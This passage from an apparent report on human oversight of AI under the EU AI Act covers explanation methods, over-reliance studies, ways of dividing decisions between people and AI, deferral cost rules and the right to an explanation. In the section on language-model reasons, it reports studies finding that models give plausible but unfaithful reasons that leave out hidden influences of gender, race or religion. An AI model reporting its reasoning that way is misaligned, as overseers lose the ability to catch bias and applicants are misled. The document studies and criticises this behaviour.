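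LIME scores many altered copies of her CV and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. If a copy with one change counts half as much as her own CV and a copy with both changes counts a quarter as much, LIME assigns about −15 to the gap and +9 to the experience. The two methods give different values because they reduce the same four scores to two numbers in different ways, not because either is wrong.

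Without the employment gap, the applicant would have 78 points. A recruiter who sees "employment gap: −13" would naturally conclude that she would have 71 and still miss the list. The two scores differ because the −13 is an average that includes the gap's effect on a much less experienced person.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that LIME and SHAP only approximate the original model, so the faithfulness of their explanations can always be questioned.

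### Counterfactuals, similar cases and evidence for each option

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Software can find one by altering the CV until the score crosses the threshold of 75. In this case, the explanation might be "Without the 14-month gap, this CV would have scored 78, enough for an interview." The recruiter can check this by entering the altered CV. But there are usually several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to show. For example, a management certificate might also have raised the score above 75. A provider may prefer to show changes that applicants can still make, which would rule out the gap.

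The software can also explain an output by showing similar past cases. It retrieves the earlier CVs most similar to the applicant's, along with what happened to those applicants. The recruiter might learn that the chain rejected four of the five most similar applicants. The choice of cases depends heavily on how the software measures similarity, and the outcomes reflect any prejudice of the recruiters who made those decisions.

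The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. If the decision is whether to interview an applicant, it might list eight years of experience and a team of twenty in favor, and the lack of recent work against. Fok and Weld expect this to keep people active in forming the decision and reduce the influence of a first suggestion, but to require more effort per case.

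### Reasons written by language models

If the filter uses a language model, the model can also write a reason, such as "Other candidates show more recent leadership experience." These reasons are easy to read, but they may not reflect what determined the score.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether language models' explanations of their own outputs are faithful. It argues that the models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and that bias or a tendency to please can lead them to give coherent but misleading reasons. Developers have had trouble measuring faithfulness. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning.

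Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the name ("Neil" or "Neila"), and counted how often the decision flipped. They called an influence hidden if the model cited it as a justification in at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

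In the hiring task, hidden influences of gender and race shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of women and of applicants with names or other cues associated with Black people. In a lending task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but said good credit outweighed it in the other.

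*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that such tests can mislead, because even removing a comma can change a model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing how many answers flip in each direction. Random flips should be about equally common in both directions, whereas a real preference produces more in one.

Mayne and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They asked other AI models to predict how each model would decide a similar case, first without its stated reasons and then with them. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the reasons and *b* their accuracy with them, the gain is

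*G* = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

If the reasons raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so *G* is 25%. The measured values of *G* ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons from other models that gave the same answer. This suggests that a model's reasons contain some information about how it decides, contrary to the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

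However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. Its answer changed to swerving when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

The two sets of results are compatible because stated reasons can convey a model's main criteria and still omit a small influence of gender, which is the kind of influence an overseer most needs to know about. The predictors were AI models, so a recruiter might gain less from the same reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

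### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate, but mostly on tasks where the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument.

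People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw its explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks but raised it on the third, book reviews, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

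Bansal and colleagues also tested highlighting the evidence for both possible answers. This resembles evaluative AI, except that participants still saw a recommendation. The highlighting did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Fok and Weld, who both took part in that study, later argued that such results occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the output. Suppose an AI states that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

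Most explanations do not let a person verify the AI's answer. Highlighted words in a review, for example, show what influenced the AI, but a wrong answer can have a plausible explanation. If the explanation is obviously bad, the answer may still be right, so the person has to work it out from scratch.

In support, Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. By their count, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five the human and AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit of this kind. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. Bansal and colleagues also list one of the five successes, a trivia experiment, among studies in which the team did worse than the AI alone.

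Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes of three sizes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. The AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw the AI's path through the maze. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers on the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, but it had no measurable effect on the small and medium ones. In further studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when correct answers earned more money.

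The maze study changed the earlier conclusion by showing that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's output easy enough to check. But the mazes were unusually favourable, because the AI's path crossed a wall whenever it was wrong, so a careful person could always catch the mistake. No explanation can offer comparable proof that an applicant will be a bad manager.

Some parts of a hiring output are easier to verify. If the screen shows "three years of experience" and the CV lists eight, the recruiter can find the error in seconds. The evidence therefore supports explanations that point to checkable facts, but it does not show that explanations help only by making outputs easier to verify. Fok and Weld limit their claim to the quality of individual decisions and accept that explanations may help with audits and with finding faults in a model.

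### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested an explanation with a different purpose, a chart that showed how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and how much each feature contributed to the bias. The 48 participants, all laypeople in the United States, decided whether to grant parole under each of three conditions. The researchers adapted the profiles from real criminal records so that race and sex did not predict re-offending.

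| | Alone | With AI | With AI and fairness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct among denials of parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |

The explanation did not change participants' overall accuracy, but their denials of parole were more often correct with it, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white candidates. Gaps between men and women also narrowed. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations make decisions fairer.

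That conclusion is doubtful, because participants made four times as many decisions with the explanation as alone. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The reported gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

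The improvement in denials also calls for caution. Half of the candidates re-offended, so people who are right 60% of the time should normally be right in more than half of their denials. The 45.3% may partly reflect participants who, with only eight cases, denied parole to almost nobody.

The explanation did not significantly reduce automation bias (p = 0.305), which the researchers measured as agreement with the AI. It also lowered the tool's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

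The simulated advice limits what this null result can show. The AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the bias charts, so participants could not have learned from them when to follow the AI. A real fairness explanation might work better, or it might do harm if people trusted it too much.

### An employment gap that stands in for maternity leave

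The CV filter does not use the applicant's sex, but research cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that hiring tools can disadvantage protected groups even without such data.

A résumé gap can act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for another. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), an analysis of résumés, calculated gaps from dates alone, as the months between the end of one job and the start of the next. A gap of the same length can result from maternity leave, illness or prison. There is also little evidence that gaps predict poor work. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that no known published study directly establishes whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired.

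The table shows what each kind of explanation might tell the recruiter about the applicant with 58 points.

| Explanation | Possible wording | Effect on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Experience +11, employment gap −13" | Names the gap but understates its effect on her |
| Counterfactual | "Without the gap: 78 points, interview" | Exposes the gap as decisive |
| Similar past cases | "The chain rejected four of the five most similar applicants" | Hides it if all five had gaps |
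| Evidence for and against | "Against: no recent work" | Partly hides it behind a reasonable-sounding concern |
| Generated reason | "Others show more recent leadership experience" | Hides it |

Each method can also reveal more or less than it does in this example. Feature weights can hide the employment gap if the filter has several inputs that reflect it, such as total months worked and months since the last promotion. The weight of −13 might then split into −7 and −6 under two harmless labels. Similar cases can reveal the gap if the software matches applicants on everything else and shows one with a gap beside one without. A counterfactual hides the gap if the provider shows only changes that the applicant can still make.

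Even the best explanation does not mention maternity. The recruiter has to recognise that a gap this long in the CV of a woman in her thirties may well be parental leave, and then ask whether the chain wants to penalise it.

As with the fraud flags, only an analyst with many files can tell whether the filter puts women at a disadvantage overall. The analyst can use the paired method from Arcuschin and colleagues. Suppose 50 of the 400 applicants have gaps of over a year. The analyst runs each of those 50 CVs through the filter twice, once as submitted and once with the gap closed. If closing the gap moves nine applicants above 75 points and none below, the gap clearly affects scores. If eight of the nine are women, the chain has a discrimination problem to investigate. The analyst can also read the reasons the filter generated for the nine. If only two of those reasons mention the gap, recruiters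 should not rely on them to find out why someone missed the list.

This case also shows a limit of the verification argument. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A reason such as "she has never managed a whole store" might be true, easy to check, and helpful in predicting her performance. But if the gap actually lowered her score, that reason conceals possible sex discrimination, and checking it only makes the recruiter more confident. To protect fundamental rights here, an overseer needs a faithful explanation, even if it doesn't show how well the applicant would do the job.

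### Correct interpretation and generated reasons

Under Article 14(4)(c), interpreting an output correctly means taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns this and the Act's other design requirements into a checklist of 488 questions for recruitment systems that use another company's general-purpose model. The team developed the checklist with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

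The checklist's questions on correct interpretation cover which tools overseers get, such as feature weights or counterfactuals, how they learn to use them, and whether a third-party model writes the explanations. If one does, the provider has to show that it has considered that the explanations may be unreliable, and explain how it reduces the risk. The questions on Article 13 cover whether the information shown to recruiters accurately reflects the process that generated the output, and how the provider verified this.

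Article 14 does not mention faithfulness, but it comes close to requiring it by saying that overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" the system's output. If the filter lowers an applicant's score because of an employment gap but the generated explanation cites a lack of leadership, a recruiter who believes the explanation will misinterpret the score because of how the product was designed. A provider that displays generated reasons without testing them will find it hard to argue that it enabled correct interpretation. A label such as "AI-written, may be inaccurate" would be honest, but the recruiter still would not know what lowered the score. An employer could also repeat the false reason to an applicant who asks for an explanation under Article 86.

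Providers may object that they cannot look inside a closed model, a problem Punzi and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the evidence they suggest, such as feature weights calculated from the model's internal representations, is available only for open models. The developer of a general-purpose model only has to give fairly high-level documentation to companies that build on it, and more detailed information is reserved for the authorities. Under Article 25(4), the developer and the company that sells the recruitment system are expected to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance, but the seller must still ensure that the system meets the high-risk requirements.

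The objection is weaker for paired tests, which need only inputs and outputs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran such tests on both open models and closed ones such as GPT-4.1. A provider can fill the employment gaps in a few hundred test CVs, compare the scores, and check whether the generated reasons mention the change. If the reasons usually omit it, the provider could replace them with the score the CV would get without the gap, and show that to the recruiter.

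Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users. The provider could more directly test what recruiters understand by adapting the method of Mayne and colleagues to people. It would show recruiters a score, with or without the generated reason, and ask them to predict whether the same applicant would reach the interview list without the gap. If the reasons do not improve these predictions, they probably do not help recruiters interpret the score.

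## Ways of dividing a decision between human and AI

When a recruiter reads the explanation for an applicant's score of 58, she has usually seen the score already. The supermarket chain could instead have her read the CV before she sees the score, or give her only the CVs on which the filter's confidence is low. Each of these is a mode of collaboration, which determines who sees what, in which order, and who decides which cases. The choice of mode can change the decisions even if the software and staff stay the same.

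### AI advice first

In the most familiar mode, the person sees the case and the AI's output together and then decides. For example, when a caseworker opens a housing benefit claim, the screen already shows the AI's recommendation to refuse it. This is fast and protects against slips such as forgetting an income rule. The main drawback is anchoring, which means the caseworker starts from the recommendation and adjusts it too little, and she may never form her own view.

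Prison officials in Catalonia confirm or change the risk ratings given by RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), they disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Most of the agreement may concern low-risk inmates, so these figures do not prove careless review. But an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change, which makes agreeing easier.

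### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing, which makes people think first, can counter anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it on 199 laypeople. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

The ordinary interfaces showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing interfaces required participants to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it.

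| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Complexity rating (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. It did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore mostly replaced errors from following bad advice with errors from rejecting good advice. A welfare office might accept that if following mistaken advice to refuse a claim does more harm than rejecting good advice.

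Participants found the forcing interfaces more complex, though not more mentally demanding. The more they trusted and liked an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An office that lets its staff choose the interface they like most may therefore get the one that is worst for catching errors. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing than others did. The three forcing interfaces did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a compulsory first answer to a 30-second delay.

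A later test was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some answered both, and some answered neither. People who got the assumption questions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who got the what-if questions, but no group did significantly better than the one that got no questions. The abstract's claim that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance is stronger than this result supports. The questions did not measurably add to the workload. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although those who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often.

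### Human judgement first, then AI

One of the forcing interfaces is also a separate way of dividing the decision. The caseworker reads the claim and records "grant" or "refuse" before seeing the AI's output, and may then revise her answer. This protects her first judgement from anchoring, but it requires effort on every claim, including the easy ones.

People who judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment may change their judgement once they see it. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain judged mock criminal cases from witness statements. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgement, and their accuracy fell to 43%. This was not significantly better than the other group's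 34% at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups also ended with similar accuracy.

Professionals may instead rely on AI too little. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who made their own judgement first reported 65%. The second group revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. They took no longer than the first group and were no more accurate (90% against 91%), while the AI alone reached 94%. With only 11 and 8 radiologists in the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

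Requiring caseworkers to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output makes most sense where they know something that the AI does not. The software should also keep this first judgement, so that a supervisor can see whether the AI's output led the caseworker to abandon a correct decision.

### AI as a check on a finished decision

Here the caseworker decides without seeing any AI output, and the system flags the case only if its own result differs. This protects against human mistakes without anchoring the original decision, and it lets caseworkers keep practising the whole task. The check has to run before the letter goes out, or the claimant suffers the effects of any mistake until it is corrected.

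Suppose caseworkers get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the AI judges 90% of the claims correctly, whether or not the caseworker did. It will raise an alert on 45 of the 50 mistakes and on 95 of the 950 correct decisions. Somebody then has to give 140 files a second review instead of all 1,000, and about a third of those 140 contain a mistake.

The original caseworker is probably the wrong person to review these disagreements, since the radiologists hardly ever changed a diagnosis they had already made. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle them.

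A provider can make the check automatic or leave it to the caseworker to request. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) includes both versions in an experiment on university course advising, where the AI catches an invalid course choice that the adviser missed. An automatic check seems safer, because people rarely ask for help with a mistake they have not noticed. Article 6(3) may exempt some tools of this kind from the high-risk rules, including Article 14.

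### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI is a way of collaborating as well as a kind of explanation, and *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts it with the AI-first and human-first orders. The caseworker might see three payslips, the income limit, and a list of weekly deposits that may or may not be wages, but no proposed answer that she could simply accept.

This approach takes more time and loses the AI's judgement on claims where it is better than hers. The selection of evidence can also steer her, since a screen with five reasons to refuse and one to grant comes close to a recommendation. A provider should therefore test whether the evidence leads to more refusals for some groups, just as it would test a score.

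This mode suits questions of hardship, where the office wants a person's judgement. For routine income calculations, it would mostly slow people down.

### Deferral of uncertain cases

In deferral, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Staff avoid a caseload too large to review properly and have more time for difficult cases. However, nobody reviews the cases left to the AI before they are decided.

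The rule for dividing them is simple. Let *m* be the chance that the model is wrong about a claim, *h* the chance that the caseworker is wrong about it, *C* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. The office should send the claim to the caseworker if

*h* × *C* + *r* < *m* × *C*.

Two invented claims show how it works. A wrong decision costs €2,000, including the harm to the family, and a review costs €30.

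| | Tenant with a salary | Self-employed tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of error | 2% | 30% |
| Caseworker's chance of error | 5% | 12% |
| Expected cost if the model decides | €40 | €600 |
| Expected cost if the caseworker decides | €100 + €30 = €130 | €240 + €30 = €270 |
| Who should decide | Model | Caseworker |

The model's uncertainty alone does not justify deferring a claim to a caseworker. If the caseworker were also wrong about 30% of self-employed tenants, the office would pay for the review without reducing errors. The office therefore needs to know how accurate its staff are on the claims they would receive, which are likely to be harder than average.

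The rule's result also depends on whose costs the office counts. If it counted only its own administrative expenses of €100 per error, the self-employed tenant's claim would stay with the model (€30 against €42), even though the family would lose just as much from an error.

An organisation can set an error limit instead of assigning a number to the harm from each mistake. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops rules that release as many AI answers as possible while controlling their error rate, and send the rest to experts. The experts also evaluate some AI answers so that the organisation can tell which rules are reliable. The overall error rate could still be within the limit when the rate for one group of claimants is much higher.

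Deferral can also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that sometimes withheld advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring. Others tended to accept less of it. The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI can choose the right moments to do so.

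### Whether anyone oversees the cases the model keeps

Suppose the model decides 800 of 1,000 claims itself and gets 3% of them wrong. No caseworker receives those 24 claims, because the model's confidence in its decisions on them was high.

Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to override an output "in any particular situation", so the caseworkers must at least be able to open the 800 claims. The system may still comply if they can open the claims but have no reason to, because Article 14 does not require a person to look at every output.

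Such oversight may be ineffective. An office that reviewed a random 40 of the 800 claims would find, on average, only about one of the 24 mistakes. Sampling is better at revealing that the system has deteriorated. If the error rate rose to 10%, the same sample would contain about four mistakes.

The office can do better by letting only the model's proposals to grant take effect without human review. A caseworker then reviews every proposed refusal, so any mistakes that go unreviewed cost the public money rather than leaving an applicant without rent. This fits the purpose of Article 14 and avoids most of the difficulty with solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Partial grants should also go to a caseworker, because they refuse part of what the applicant requested.

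An office that lets the model decide refusals and reviews only a sample of them would have a weak case under Article 14(2), because it could easily have reduced the risk. No court has ruled on this yet.

### AI shortlisting before human choice

In shortlisting, the AI reduces a large pool to a short list and a person chooses from it, as when the recruiter sees only the CV filter's top 40 applicants. This keeps her workload manageable, but she cannot correct the filter's mistakes about applicants she never sees.

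*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines a less restrictive version at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

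Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.7 means that a woman's chance of being contacted was 70% of a man's.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (top of its list, if recruiters had contacted everyone on it) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
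| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found in their own search | 0.876 |

All the selections favoured men, and the AI's did so most. Kaya and Bogers conclude that human and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts". The comparison with the AI alone supports human involvement quite well. The advantage over recruiters who skipped the list is less certain, because recruiters chose whether to use it for each vacancy, often based on the sector or the difficulty of the job. They may have used it more for jobs where women were easier to find. The paper also reports a gap of 0.063 between the two groups, but the means in the table differ by 0.041. The larger figure matches the gap for candidates found in later searches.

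It is also unclear how the recruiters made the lists fairer, since the search results hid names, photographs and gender. The ratio compares everyone with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified for the job.

The breakdown is still useful to a designer. The recruiters improved on the AI's list when they chose from it, but their selections were fairest when they searched beyond it. A recruiter at the supermarket chain who sees only the top 40 CVs cannot search further. The chain could give her access to the other 360 and time to search them, or add some randomly chosen applicants to her list.

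### Two independent reviewers

A person and an AI can also judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this the hybrid confirmation tree. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and all their errors are unrelated. The tree is then right with probability

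*p* × *a* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *p*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *p* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.8, the total is 0.60 + 0.1125 + 0.15, or about 86%. The office needs the second person for 35% of the claims.

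Berger and colleagues applied the tree to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The tree's decisions were right 4.45 percentage points more often than those of people who received AI advice. The difference arose in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was right in these cases, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, but an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time.

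When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Human oversight under the AI Act is meant to catch the system's harmful errors, so this result is a concern. A welfare office that used the tree could make fewer mistakes overall but let through more of the wrongful refusals that the AI proposes.

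The second person also takes up staff time, since the tree needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An office could give this role to its most experienced caseworkers, since they would see only the disputed claims. The results come from recombining earlier answers by people who had not worked in this arrangement, so real use might go differently.

### Article 14(5) and the two-person check

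The AI Act requires two human reviewers in one situation, remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system compares faces in a crowd with a database of photographs. Under Article 14(5) in the European Commission's consolidated text, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

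The two-person rule has a wide exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, and authorities have the most use for such systems. A police force that relies on the exception must still be able to oversee the system effectively under the rest of Article 14.

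Where the rule applies, its value depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Matching photographs of strangers is hard even for professionals such as passport officers. A face recognition system makes it harder because it searches many faces for the most similar one. Its false matches therefore tend to be lookalikes, which people also confuse.

Suppose the system produces 100 false matches, and each officer wrongly confirms 20 of them. If the officers' mistakes were unrelated, only 4 matches would get past both. But suppose 20 of the matches are close lookalikes, which each officer confirms 80% of the time, and the other 80 are easy, which each confirms 5% of the time. Each officer still confirms 20 on average (16 + 4), but about 13 now get past both. Even though the officers work separately, their mistakes overlap because they compare the same two photographs for each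 match.

The datasets in Berger and colleagues contain no face matching, but they show the same pattern. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, disagreed with it only 47% of the time. So people often make the same mistakes as an AI even when it can't influence them. Officers who check a proposed match do see the system's answer, and the mock criminal cases suggest that seeing it makes their judgement worse.

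"Separately" should at least mean that the second officer does not know what the first one decided, though Article 14(5) does not specify this. A deployer could go further by hiding the similarity score and mixing in pairs of photographs that are known not to match, so that "no" becomes a normal answer. Giving the second officer different evidence, such as another photograph of the person or proof that she was elsewhere, would help most, because two people closely examining the same image may add less than one person who checks the facts by telephone.

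### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out through a series of actions. In the welfare office, an agent might fetch tax records, write to the claimant, calculate the benefit and send the decision. If each of 20 linked steps is right 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right only 67% of the time. The later steps can also all look reasonable even when they follow from an early mistake, such as opening the wrong tax record.

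The caseworker could approve each step, but 40 claims a day would mean 800 approvals, and she would soon approve them without checking. She could also review the agent's plan in advance, but in the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about the plan did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with no questions.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A caseworker might similarly take a completed checklist as proof that the agent had read the right documents.

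With agents, the main design question becomes when they must stop for human approval. The welfare office could let the agent read records and draft letters freely, but require a caseworker's approval before it contacts an employer, stops a payment or sends a refusal. The caseworker should see the source documents as well as the agent's summary before deciding.

### Matching the mode to the task

An office can combine several modes. It might let the model grant routine claims, have caseworkers judge possible refusals before they see its output, and give them evidence without a recommendation when they assess hardship. None of these experiments compares all seven modes, so the table shows where each seems to fit best, given its drawbacks and the evidence so far.

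| Mode | Time pressure | Caseload | Reversibility | Where the human knowledge lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | High | High | Mistakes are easy to undo | In spotting plain errors in an output |
| Human first, then AI | Low | Low to medium | Mistakes are hard to undo | In facts or expertise that the AI lacks |
| AI as a check | Low enough to run the check before the decision takes effect | Medium | Mistakes are hard to undo | In the whole case, apart from occasional slips |
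| Evidence without a recommendation | Low | Low | Mistakes are hard to undo | In judgements about hardship and proportionality |
| Deferral | High for routine cases, low for the rest | Very high | The model keeps only decisions that are easy to undo | In a minority of cases that the model can recognise |
| AI shortlisting | Medium | Very high | Rejections stay open until a person has searched beyond the list | In comparing candidates and finding overlooked ones |
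| Two independent reviewers | Low | Low, or few disagreements | Mistakes are hard to undo | In several people with different evidence |

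## Explanations and challenges for the people affected

A welfare claimant normally sees only the decision letter, regardless of how the office divided the decision between its caseworkers and an AI system. But she may be the only person who can tell that the office used the wrong income figure. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is being used on them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. The GDPR contains an older right to an explanation, which the courts have already tested.

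### Notice that a system is in use

Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must tell those people that they are subject to such a system. This duty applies even when a caseworker signs the decision, but the deployer does not have to reveal the system's output. For law enforcement, the information rules in the EU's data protection directive for police apply instead.

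The paragraph does not specify when or where to tell her. A sentence deep in the application form might satisfy the wording, but a line in the refusal letter would be much more useful, because that is when she needs to know there is something to ask about.

### Who can ask for an explanation, and about what

Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if:

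- the deployer took a decision about her on the basis of output from an Annex III system
- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on her own view, so the office cannot deny her an explanation by insisting that the refusal was correct. The right also covers decisions that a caseworker formally takes. It is less clear how much the output must have influenced the caseworker. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. Recital 171 of the Act uses the same word, but Article 86 does not.

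The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the procedure. An honest account of that role could reveal, for example, that the system recommended refusal and the caseworker agreed without opening the applicant's payslips.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, the second area in Annex III. It also does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, unless the system is listed in Annex III. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

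Borrowers may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 when a lender buys a score from a credit agency. The article covers only decisions "taken by the deployer", and in this case the agency is the deployer but the lender takes the decision.

Article 86 also sets no deadline for an answer. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 86 is not on the list of provisions that carry these fines. The penalty for failing to explain a decision therefore depends largely on national law.

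### Whether the right applies yet

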